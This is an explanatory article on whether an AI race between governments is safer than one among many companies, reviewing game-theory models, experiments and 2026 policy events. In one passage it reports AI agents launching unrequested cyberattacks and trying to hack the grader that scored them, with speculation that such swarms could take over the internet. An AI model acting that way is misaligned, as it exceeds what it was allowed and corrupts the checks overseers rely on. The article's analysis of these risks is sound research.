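# Is an AI race between governments safer than a race among many private developers?

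## What is being compared, and where does the claim come from?

In an artificial intelligence (AI) race, several developers compete to build the most capable AI system first. In a private race, the developers are companies, and each decides how fast to move and how much effort to put into safety. In a state-led race, they are governments that own, direct or closely steer AI development in their countries. Both kinds of race can be dangerous, because safety work takes time and a developer that stops to do it may fall behind. It is less clear which kind, if either, is more dangerous.

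Brian Tomasik gave an early answer in *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013). He wrote the essay for the Foundational Research Institute (now the Center on Long-Term Risk), which hosts a version he last updated in February 2016. He spends most of it warning against state-led races. He thought governments would probably end up controlling AI, because no powerful military would let private research on it continue indefinitely, and he expected the US military to confiscate the work from Google or Facebook at some point. He cited the Manhattan Project, the Space Race and ARPANET (the forerunner of the internet) as signs that the US government can make technical breakthroughs when it tries hard. He argued that a race between hostile states would then tempt each to skimp on safety and treat AI as a weapon.

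The claim in favour of governments comes later in the essay, almost in passing. A friend had told Tomasik that it might be unwise to publicise the idea of an AI arms race, because governments could take it seriously and start racing sooner. Tomasik answered that a race between governments "could easily be preferable to a Wild West race" among a dozen private developers. His reasons were that a dozen developers may find it impossible to coordinate or compromise, and that governments that recognise the danger may be able to impose moratoria (temporary legal halts) on private development. He added that if governments begin to take arms races seriously, private developers will also have cause to "step on the gas pedal". He did not discuss how long governments might take to impose a moratorium after becoming alarmed. Until they did, the world would have both a race between governments and a faster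 private race.

The same essay also contains evidence against the moratorium. Tomasik quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who had discussed the dangers of advanced AI with cadets and staff at West Point, the US Army's academy. Their consensus was that the US government would not try to prevent the creation of advanced AI, because doing so would only make it more likely that a foreign power built it first. On this view, the rivalry that draws governments into a race also gives them a reason not to interfere with their own developers.

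Another difficulty is that Tomasik compares two governments with twelve companies, so both the kind of racer and the number of racers change. Bargaining might be easier between two racers than among twelve, whether they are governments or companies. If the advantage comes from the smaller number, merging companies would work as well as a government takeover.

### The game behind the claim

Tomasik also posted the essay on LessWrong, a forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk. In the comments under *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, he put his point in terms of game theory. A race between the United States and China has just two parties, he wrote, so they "have a shot at treaties" and at the cooperation that can develop in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Unregulated private developers face a prisoner's dilemma with many players, where such cooperation is much harder.

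In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if neither does. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that two developers each choose whether to work carefully or hurry. If both are careful, each gets 3. If both hurry, each gets 2. If only one hurries, it gets 4 and the careful one gets 1. Each developer therefore gains by hurrying, whether the other is careful (4 rather than 3) or hurries too (2 rather than 1). So both hurry and get 2 each, when they could have had 3.

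Game theorists call such an outcome an equilibrium, meaning that no party can gain by changing only its own choice. For example, where everyone drives on the right, a driver who switches to the left causes a crash. The outcome can change when developers face the same choice repeatedly, because a developer may hold back if it fears that hurrying today will lead its rival to hurry tomorrow.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race between states to build superintelligence, an AI system that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks, is instead a trust dilemma. Each state prefers mutual restraint to racing and will race only if it believes that the other will. In the numbers above, this amounts to cutting the reward for hurrying alone from 4 to 2, because a state that wins through haste may lose control of what it has built. Being careful is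 then the best response to a careful rival (3 rather than 2), while hurrying is still the best response to a hurried one (2 rather than 1). This gives two equilibria, one where both states are careful and one where both hurry, and the outcome depends on what each state believes the other will do. An agreement would mainly have to reassure each state, through verification, that the other is keeping to its limits.

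This picture is more hopeful than the prisoner's dilemma, but it depends on its assumptions. Katzke and Futerman suppose, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and well informed about it. A government that does not believe in the danger will still expect a payoff of 4.

James Miller, an economist who joined the LessWrong discussion, was more pessimistic about governments than Tomasik. He quoted his book *Singularity Rising*, in which rival nations know that haste could destroy the world and desperately want an agreement, but the prisoner's dilemma keeps them from reaching one. Having only two parties does not help much if neither can see what the other is doing. In one of Miller's scenarios, a US president considers mutual monitoring with China but gives up the idea because each side could show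 the other a fake programme while continuing the real one in secret.

Racers also have a reason to hurry because they bear only part of the danger they create. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses the term "hazard externality" for the danger that a racer creates for others and therefore ignores when it chooses its speed. For example, if three companies have equal stakes and one of them adds a risk of a disaster that would ruin all three, it counts only a third of the expected loss. The fraction would be even smaller if Gan included losses to the public. The usual remedy is a common rule that limits speed or requires safety measures for every racer at once, so that nobody falls behind by obeying it.

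The disaster in question is usually loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and nobody can stop or correct it. Systems can acquire unintended goals in ordinary ways. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Such a mistake is harmless in a game and would become loss of control only in a system capable enough to resist correction.

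In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes an incident in the summer of 2026 involving a swarm of AI agents from the rival company OpenAI. The agents launched cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack into the "grader" that evaluated their performance. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. In February, Bengio and colleagues had judged that current systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control, though they also warned that organisations deploying AI may come under pressure to cut back on safeguards that are costly or slow to develop.

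### Three meanings of "safer"

One reader on LessWrong accepted that two governments might bargain more easily, but replied that governments "have some really scary terminal values", meaning ultimate goals. Another reader suggested that an existing branch of government, such as the military or the intelligence service, would build an AI to serve its own narrow aims, from "build a superweapon" to "control all citizens". The objection concerns the goals a government would give an AI rather than accidents, since an AI that does exactly what a secret police force asks is fully under control.

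"Safer" can mean at least three things: less risk of accidents and loss of control, less risk of war, or less risk of tyranny. Katzke and Futerman treat all three as dangers of a race between states, and they attribute the risks of war and tyranny to the same military advantage that makes the race attractive.

Their argument about war starts from nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power is secure because it can threaten to strike back after any attack. If superintelligence could undermine that threat, a rival's project would endanger the state's survival even before anyone used it, and the state might attack data centres and chip factories while it still could. It might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons, hoping to keep the war small. A foreign government has less reason to attack a company that sells software than a military programme, unless it expects the military to get the company's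 work anyway.

Katzke and Futerman see a risk of tyranny, because a system able to defeat foreign armies would also give its controllers unprecedented power at home. A race makes this risk worse, since the state has to work quickly and in secret, without asking the public. A company that controlled such a system would hold the same power, and voters could not remove its directors.

A race can be safe in one of these respects and dangerous in another. Two governments that inspect each other's laboratories might avoid accidents while each gains tight control over its own population. A dozen competing firms might keep power dispersed, but each would ignore most of the danger it creates. Tomasik gives two reasons for preferring governments, bargaining and moratoria. Both work by slowing development, so they bear mainly on accidents and loss of control. He lists the use of AI for totalitarian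 purposes among the ways a government project could go wrong, and gives no reason to think governments would be the better choice in that respect.

### Four arrangements, and the one in place in late 2026

Tomasik compared a race among companies with a race between governments. In practice companies and governments can share the work in several ways, and the table sets out four.

| Arrangement | Who sets the pace | Illustration |
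|---|---|---|
| Private race | Each company, with little state involvement | Tomasik's "Wild West" of a dozen developers |
| Two-level race | Each company, while governments also compete with one another | The United States and China in late 2026 |
| National projects | One government-run or government-controlled effort in each country | A "Manhattan Project" for AI |
| Joint international project | The member governments together | A shared laboratory for a coalition of states |

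National projects have had official support. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence. The joint project exists only as a proposal. *My rough ranking of different ways superintelligence could be developed*, a forum post, places an international coalition at the safe end. This is one person's judgement, and it rests on the hope that the coalition would be ten years or more ahead of rogue projects, since with a smaller lead it would itself be in a race.

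The current race is the two-level one. Companies still own the leading systems and choose their own speed. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). President Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The commitments are voluntary (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*), and Gan points out that the Accord contains no penalties and no limit on how fast anyone develops. Earlier that month Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had each announced a slowdown at their own companies (ABC News, 2026, *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*). Anthropic was meanwhile preparing to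 sell shares to the public, and Basu says its prospectus lays out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. The confiscation that Tomasik expected had not happened.

The governments still compete. ABC News' *China and the US are competing for AI dominance* (2026) reports that Trump has repeatedly said "whoever wins AI, wins", and that Washington restricts China's access to the most advanced chips while Beijing accuses the United States of seeking an AI monopoly. The US government also accuses China of copying American systems through "distillation", which means training one model on another's answers. China denies it, according to The Straits Times' *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* (2026). At their September summit, the two countries agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026),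 though this is far short of a limit on either side's development.

The race between companies and the race between governments intensify each other. Company leaders say competition with Chinese firms is a key reason they are hurrying, and Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the US restrictions on chips partly to a belief that the first country to reach human-level AI would gain irreversible dominance. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier developers (the organisations that build the most capable AI systems of their time) signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development. The signatories said that each company and each country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

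The head of a private developer has also made the West Point argument. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants legal limits on speed but rejects a halt as infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". The cadets had expected their government to reason this way about a ban on AI.

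## Does a race get more dangerous as more developers join?

Tomasik's comparison involves both the number of racers and the kind of racer. To isolate the effect of number, we can assume that all the racers are alike and that nobody coordinates, so there are no treaties, industry standards or laws. Each racer chooses its own speed and safety effort, expecting the others to do whatever suits them best. Researchers have built several mathematical models of such a race. In most of them, adding racers makes the race more dangerous, but how much more depends on how much a racer gains by coming first, which may differ between companies and governments.

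### Cutting safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely. It then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that leaves every team with nothing.

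For example, a team with capability 0.8 and safety 0.5 scores 0.3. It loses to a less capable team, with capability 0.6 and safety 0.2, which scores 0.4 and then has an 80% chance of causing a disaster. The maximum capability, μ, measures how much capability matters relative to risk-taking. If μ is large, the teams usually differ so much in capability that cutting safety rarely changes who wins.

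The last parameter is enmity, e, which measures how much worse a team finds a rival's victory than its own. A team's own success is worth 1 to it, a disaster is worth 0, and a rival's success is worth 1 − e. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) gives the example of e = 0.4, where a team finds a rival's victory 40% as bad as a disaster.

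In the first case, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, when developers knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so it gains seε/μ. But in the one race out of n that it would have won anyway, its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster, so it loses ε/n on average. The gain and loss balance when s = μ/(en). If this is more than 1, the team chooses complete safety.

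The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en). With μ = 1 and e = 1, it is 50% for two teams, 80% for five and 92% for twelve. A team in a large field takes less care because it will probably lose, and its own precautions make no difference if it does. Cutting them still improves its chances of winning as much as it would in a small field.

In this formula, the risk depends on enmity and the number of teams only through their product, so halving either one reduces the risk by the same amount. With e = 0.5 and μ = 1, two teams choose complete safety, while twelve run a risk of 83%. The formula also gives a first answer about Tomasik's two governments. They run the same risk as twelve companies if the governments' enmity is six times the companies', for example 0.6 compared with 0.1. With a smaller ratio, the governments are safer.

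Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. Take two teams with μ = 2 and e = 1. If neither team knows any capabilities, both choose complete safety. If each knows only its own, the risk is 33%, because a team that finds itself weak cuts precautions to compensate. If both capabilities are public, the risk is 42%. The weaker team can then win only by setting its safety below the leader's by more than the difference in capability. The leader takes as many precautions as it can without making that worthwhile, which is very few when the two teams are close in capability. The top two teams tend to be close when there are many teams, so with twelve teams the risk is 83% to 85% whatever they know.

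An extra team does not always add risk. If capability matters enough, every team takes full safety precautions until the number of teams reaches a certain size. With μ = 2, e = 0.5 and no information, the risk is zero with four teams, 20% with five and 67% with twelve.

Extra teams can even lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams cut safety, and the winner of a large field is rarely weak. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the risk is 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five. But with twelve teams, even fairly strong ones cut safety, and the risk rises to 29%. Twelve teams are safer than two only when μ is above about 7.5, where the risk with two teams is already little more than 1%. This exception therefore hardly weakens Tomasik's case for a smaller field. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that teams should merge.

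### How long will a lab wait?

The teams in that model choose how careful to be, whereas the labs in Gan's model choose how fast to go by deciding what share of their computing power to spend on making their AI more capable. Each lab also spends a fixed 5% on safety research, and the rest goes to customers. The race covers a "takeoff period", which starts with the first AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

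Going slower gives safety research more time. In Gan's numbers, one year of that research cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. But a slow lab also spends more months with systems that are already dangerous. Gan combines the two effects in V, the "value of a month", which is the hazard the industry avoids if every lab takes one month longer. Hazard here is the monthly chance of catastrophe added up over the whole period.

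A lab compares this benefit with what the delay would cost it, which depends on four quantities:

- N is the number of labs.
- r is the monthly discount rate, or how much a lab dislikes waiting a month for its reward. Gan sets it at 0.25%.
- κ (kappa) measures how decisive the contest is. At Gan's value of 7.5% a month, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5.
- π (pi) is the share of the prize in everything the labs have at stake. Each lab also has a business that keeps its value if the lab loses the race but not if there is a catastrophe. Gan makes the prize three times as valuable as one such business, so with three labs it is half of the total.

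Suppose all the labs are level and one of them considers a month's delay. It would lose r by waiting and κ(N−1)π/N through worse odds of winning the prize. In return it would avoid only V/N of hazard, because its own work creates one Nth of the danger. Multiplying both sides by N shows that the lab accepts the delay only if

V ≥ Nr + κ(N−1)π.

Both terms on the right grow with the number of labs. The first grows because each lab is responsible for a smaller part of the danger. The second grows because each lab has more rivals to take the prize from, although the prize becomes a smaller part of the total stakes. Under a common rule, no lab's odds of winning change, and the labs together count the whole danger. A month's delay is then worthwhile whenever V is at least r, which is 0.25%.

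Gan's results for different numbers of labs are as follows.

| Arrangement | Hazard a month's delay must avoid | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two labs racing | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four labs racing | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

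In this model, five labs give the same speed and risk as four. Because 5% of computing power is reserved for safety, research can use at most 95%, and four labs already reach that limit. Twelve labs could go no faster, so their risk should also be about 81%. Cutting the number of labs from twelve to four would therefore not lower the risk, but cutting it from three to two would lower it by 22 percentage points. The common rule lowers the risk far more than any change in the number of labs.

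These probabilities come from a scenario and are not estimates of the real danger, so the direction of the effect is more informative than the percentages. The 75% for three labs is an assumption that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then chose κ so that three labs would spend half their computing power on research. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead, the common rule reduces it to 3.8%. Gan also notes that AI researchers' median answers in surveys are lower than 25%, at 5% to 10%.

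Even the direction of the effect depends partly on how one counts the danger. The table assumes that the total hazard at a given speed is the same however many labs there are. Gan also considers a version in which each lab adds a fixed amount of hazard. In that version, a lab doesn't take less account of the danger it creates as others join, while its share of the prize keeps shrinking. The pressure on each lab peaks at three labs and then falls, so research need not increase as more labs join. Gan's formula for this version gives a threshold of about 7.5% for two labs and 4.9% for twelve, so each of the twelve would go more slowly than each of the two. But six times as many labs could cause a catastrophe. Gan calculated the total risk for one to five labs and found that it rose with each added lab.

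Gan finds a clearer exception in an ideal form of open source, where every lab publishes its capability findings at once. No lab can then get ahead, so they have no reason to race. Each lab's research also advances every other lab, so each takes into account all the hazard its research adds. As a result, the labs slow to the pace of the common rule, however many there are. In practice, labs publish late and keep some work private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

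### Two governments against a dozen companies

Gan does not apply this formula to a race between governments. The comparison below is an illustration that uses Gan's numbers and starts by treating two governments as if they were two labs.

With r at 0.25%, κ at 7.5% and a prize worth three times each racer's other stake, a month's delay must avoid about 5.0% of hazard to be worthwhile to a racer when there are two racers, 8.3% when there are three and 19.5% when there are twelve. Two governments would be much more willing to wait than the companies. This supports Tomasik's preference for the smaller race, but only if the governments care about winning in the same way as companies do.

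A lead in military technology could be worth more to governments than a lead in the market is to companies. If so, Tomasik's argument depends on how much more decisive the governments' contest is. For two racers, the threshold is 0.5% + 0.6κ, where κ measures how decisive the contest is. This equals the threshold for three labs when κ is about 12.9%, or 1.7 times Gan's value for companies, and the threshold for twelve labs when κ is about 31.7%, or 4.2 times Gan's value.

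These multiples are easier to judge when converted into the chance that a developer with a year's lead beats a given rival. In Gan's contest between companies, a year's lead multiplies the odds of beating one rival by 2.5, which gives the leader a 71% chance. Two governments would be as impatient as three companies if a year's lead gave the leader an 82% chance. They would be as impatient as twelve companies only if it gave a 98% chance, which would make the contest close to winner-take-all.

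The figure of 4.2 makes the governments look safer than they are because it compares thresholds, not speeds. Four companies already race as fast as they can, so adding eight more changes the threshold but not the speed. If the contest between two governments were about 2.3 times as decisive, they would reach the four-company threshold and also race at full speed. The model would then give them the same 81% risk as twelve companies.

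A larger prize would not have the same effect as a more decisive contest. Even if the two governments had nothing at stake but the prize, the threshold would be 8.0%, slightly below that of three companies. A government with much to lose besides the prize would be more patient. If the prize were worth no more than each government's other stake, the threshold would fall from 5.0% to 3.0%.

Gan's results for companies show the same trade-off. Three labs in a contest half as decisive face a 49% risk, slightly less than the 53% faced by two labs in the standard contest. Having fewer racers lowers the risk in this model, but making the contest about twice as decisive is enough to cancel that advantage.

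### When developers compete for the same resources

In Gan's model, each new lab brings its own computers. In practice, chips, electricity and skilled researchers are scarce, and many of those a new company gets would otherwise have gone to other companies. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models this case. Firms divide scarce resources between speed, which raises their chance of reaching artificial general intelligence first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom". When the same total is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so the race is faster and the resulting AI is more likely to be disastrous.

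So a smaller field is also safer in this model, although it treats new entrants very differently from Gan's. Both models assume that coming first is very valuable, and without that assumption firms in either model would have little reason to sacrifice safety.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that firms expect to gain from achieving general intelligence only when the market is below a critical size. In larger markets, they expect to lose but race anyway. Wioletta Dziuda, a co-author, explains in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's school of public policy, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. The same reasoning would apply to a government that came to see the race as a mistake, because leaving would protect it from a disaster only if its rival also slowed down.

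The critical size also determines how extra money affects safety. More resources per firm always bring general intelligence sooner. In a field below the critical size they can also make it safer, because firms have enough for both speed and safety, but in a field above it they make it more dangerous. This could favour governments, which would be few in number and have larger budgets than most companies. The larger budgets would not help if they came with a more decisive contest.

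More developers do not always make this race more dangerous. The model includes a publicly funded project that puts safety before speed, and its entry improves the outcome in some circumstances. According to UChicago Harris, such a project could offer a safer route to the technology and encourage private competitors to be more careful. The governments Tomasik describes could not easily take this role because they would be racing each other.

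### People and language models in a race

The models assume that racers calculate their interests correctly. Two experiments from 2026 tested how people and AI systems behave when they play such a race, though neither isolates the effect of the number of racers.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment that recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed it. Participants played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player who was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units, but could lose everything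 in a setback. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had chosen it in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful with a maximum of 90% than with 60%, but they found no difference. People played unsafe more often in the 10% group, which the researchers had added later. A separate test of how much risk each person liked to take did not predict how they played.

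A rival's previous move was a better predictor. When a participant had played safe in the previous round, the odds of playing unsafe in the next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had played unsafe as if the rival had also played safe. Participants who were behind also tended to take more risks than those who were ahead. The evidence for this second finding is weaker than the paper's title suggests, since it was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. Both findings came from exploring the data after the planned tests had failed, so they need to be confirmed in a new experiment.

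If people do copy a rival's haste, a larger field could be worse because each player would see someone hurry more often, an effect the mathematical models leave out. If each rival independently has a 10% chance of playing unsafe in a given round, a player with one rival would see unsafe play in 10% of rounds, and a player with eleven rivals would see it in 69%. However, one reckless rival in eleven may alarm people less than a single reckless opponent, and Fernández Domingos and Han tested only pairs. A setback in their game also harmed only the player who suffered it, so participants could not ignore a danger to others, which is the main reason the number of developers matters in Gan's model.

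In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same two-player race, and extended it to groups of three to five. Over the first five rounds of the two-player race, GPT-5-nano played unsafe 17% of the time, Claude Opus 5 33% and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 83%, compared with 56% for people. Each larger group consisted of copies of one model, either of two from OpenAI, and these groups made 6,120 decisions over 180 races. Their shares of unsafe choices were as follows.

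| Players in the race | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 16% | 84% |
| Four | 27% | 87% |
| Five | 22% | 84% |

Neither model became steadily more reckless as the group grew, and recklessness depended far more on the model than on the number of players. The models' choices may reflect little strategy. When Pham and colleagues tested another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the game, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22% of the time.

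The figures also do not isolate the effect of an extra competitor, because the payments changed with group size. When everyone played safe, each player in a group of three earned 0.33 units a round, while each player in a group of five lost 0.2. Players in the larger group therefore had a new reason to choose unsafe development, even if they ignored how many rivals they had.

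## Is restraint easier to keep between two governments than among a dozen companies?

The models discussed so far leave out promises and retaliation, which Tomasik expected to work better between two governments than among a dozen companies. Whether the threat of retaliation works depends on how much one side can gain by cheating before the other notices, and on whether the other can still punish it by then.

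### The simplest repeated game

Suppose n developers agree to hold back. The agreement produces a benefit worth 1 each month, and each developer gets 1/n. A developer that cheats takes the whole benefit for k months, until the others notice. The agreement then collapses and everyone gets nothing.

Let δ (delta) be the weight a developer gives to next month compared with this month. If δ is 0.95, a benefit one month away counts for 95% of the same benefit today, and one a year away counts for 54%. Keeping the agreement forever is worth

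(1/n)(1 + δ + δ² + …) = (1/n) / (1 − δ).

Cheating is worth the full benefit for k months:

1 + δ + … + δ^(k−1) = (1 − δ^k) / (1 − δ).

Restraint therefore holds when 1/n is at least 1 − δ^k, or

δ^k ≥ 1 − 1/n.

At δ = 0.95, an agreement between two parties survives if cheating comes to light within 13 months, but an agreement among twelve survives only if it comes to light within one month. With two parties, δ^k must be at least 0.5, and it falls from 0.51 after 13 months to 0.49 after 14. With twelve, it must be at least 0.917, and it falls below that in the second month.

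| Parties | Longest tolerable delay, δ = 0.95 | Longest tolerable delay, δ = 0.99 | Pairs of parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13.5 months | 69 months | 1 |
| 3 | 7.9 months | 40 months | 3 |
| 4 | 5.6 months | 29 months | 6 |
| 12 | 1.7 months | 8.7 months | 66 |

More patient developers tolerate longer delays, but two parties always tolerate a delay about eight times as long as twelve parties do. Developers are also less patient when they expect the race to end soon, because it may be over before they can be punished.

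This supports Tomasik's preference for a race with two parties, although two companies with the same δ would also tolerate 13 months.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that a cheat takes everything. If cheating only doubled a developer's own share, the condition would be δ^k ≥ 0.5 for any number of parties, and twelve companies would tolerate 13 months too. The number of parties matters in the original version because a cheat among twelve can take eleven other shares. The assumption that a cheat takes everything fits a race for a dominant position better than a market where customers are slow to switch.

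### Punishing one cheat among many

The formula also assumes that everyone watches everyone else and that organising punishment takes no effort. Monitoring and punishment are both harder in a large group. Two parties have one relationship to monitor, while twelve have 66.

*Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye 1985) gives several reasons why cooperation between states becomes harder as their number grows. For example, it takes more effort to find a common interest and negotiate over it. The United States and the Soviet Union avoided war in the Cuban missile crisis, when two governments had to understand each other, whereas the crisis of 1914 involved many more.

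A larger group is also more likely to include a party that cares little about the future, cannot tell whether others are cheating, or behaves irrationally. For example, if each party independently has a 90% chance of being reliable, the chance that all eleven of a company's rivals are reliable is only 31%, compared with 90% for a government's single rival.

Cheating is also harder to punish among a dozen companies. In a race between two governments, retaliation falls on the cheat. If one of twelve companies cheats and another responds by racing, the ten that kept the agreement suffer too, and they may start racing themselves. Oye illustrates this with twenty prisoners, any one of whom can get all the others convicted by confessing. Carrying out a threat to confess in return would harm everyone and could spread defection instead of containing it. Each company may also prefer to leave enforcement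 to the others, which is the "free-riding" problem in the economist Mancur Olson's theory of collective action.

There is no fixed number of countries at which cooperation fails. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Co-operation*, proved a version of Olson's conjecture that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation through an agreement that enforces itself. But what counts as "small" depends on the problem, so three countries can be too many and 200 can be few enough. Barrett requires an agreement to be rational for the group as well as for each member. The group requirement matters because a threat to end cooperation forever would also hurt the countries carrying it out, and they might all prefer to forgive a cheater.

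One remedy is an institution that defines cheating and punishes only those who cheat. Oye's example is CoCom, through which Japan and NATO members agreed on a list of goods and technologies to keep from the Soviet Union. Companies in the same country are already subject to a government that can write a common rule and fine whoever breaks it, while two rival governments have no such authority above them. Twelve companies under an enforceable law may therefore find restraint easier than two governments that rely on retaliation, although Tomasik was comparing the governments with companies in a "Wild West".

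Governments may also be clumsy at retaliating and forgiving. Reciprocity requires a state to change its policy in response to its rival's, and Oye points out that arms suppliers and defence planners tend to resist cancelling a weapon even when the rival has shown restraint. A company's chief executive can usually change policy with less negotiation.

### When one act of cheating wins for good

The threat of retaliation deters a party only if it expects to suffer the retaliation. Oye compares a state considering a surprise attack to a player in a game played only once, because the attack changes what both sides can do afterwards. A secret push towards a far more capable AI could have the same effect.

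The repeated game can include this possibility. Let w be the chance that a cheat gains an irreversible lead before the others notice, in which case it keeps the whole benefit forever. Restraint then holds when

(1 − w)δ^k ≥ 1 − 1/n.

With δ at 0.95, a 30% chance of a permanent win cuts the delay two governments can tolerate from 13 months to 6. At 45% they can tolerate only one month, the same as twelve companies can when there is no chance of a permanent win. Above 50%, no agreement between the two governments holds, however patient they are.

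If the odds are the same, an agreement among twelve companies is more fragile than one between two governments, since it fails once w exceeds about 8%. So the possibility of a permanent win favours companies only if a secret lead is much more likely to be decisive between governments than between companies. That could be true if the winning government gains military dominance, whereas a company that pulls ahead in the market may still lose its position to a competitor or a court ruling.

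Dividing an agreement into small steps can reduce the temptation to cheat. In Oye's example, two parties trading 30 billion dollars for a billion barrels of oil have less reason to cheat if they split the deal into a series of payments and deliveries. Governments could likewise agree to a series of short-term limits, so that breaking one brings only a small lead. This would not help if even a small lead were decisive.

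### Governments may hide their work for longer

The advantage of having two parties instead of twelve would disappear if cheating stayed hidden roughly eight times as long. Suppose companies notice a rival's cheating after 1.5 months, the longest delay at which twelve of them could still maintain restraint. Two equally patient governments would lose their advantage if their cheating stayed hidden for more than about 13 months.

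Some governments have hidden dangerous work for much longer than that. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) describes how the Soviet Union ran its biological weapons programme in "closed cities" that most maps left out. South Africa assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and had five more by 1990. The United States was suspicious enough to stop exporting nuclear fuel there, but South Africa's rivals did not know how far its programme had advanced. Companies usually need to sell what they build, which reveals at least some of their progress, though they can keep their best systems for internal use.

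Secrecy can also lead a government to punish cheating that never happened. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". As Emery-Xu and colleagues recount, the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. The United States rushed to build its own. By the time it discovered the mistake in 1961, it had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The mistake happened even though only two governments were involved. They had no agreement to break, but the same mistake could have destroyed one.

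A long delay in detection therefore gives a cheat more time to benefit and an honest government more time to imagine the worst. How much inspectors could shorten that delay may differ between missiles and data centres.

### When both sides fear the same disaster

The repeated game leaves out the danger of racing, which can give developers a reason to stop even without a threat of punishment. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. The risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits depends on the more advanced of the two technologies, and it disappears once both firms have stopped. The paper suggests that the model may also apply to competition between countries such as the United States and China.

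If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, neither goes beyond a certain level of technology. At that level, the extra profit from advancing no longer makes up for the extra danger, even if the rival stays where it is. A firm that stops there knows the other will see this and stop too.

Fudenberg and Koh note that this argument extends to any number of firms. The first of twelve firms to stop knows that the other eleven will see it, the next knows that the remaining ten will, and so on until the last firm, which prefers to stop by itself. A dozen companies could therefore stop without a treaty or a law, if they were rational and could see everything.

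A dozen companies might take more risk than two before stopping. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, firms divide a growing prize according to how advanced they are. With one set of their numbers, two firms stop at a hazard of at most 0.8 per unit of time. Extending the same rule to twelve firms raises this limit to about 1.2, because each firm has more rivals to take a share from.

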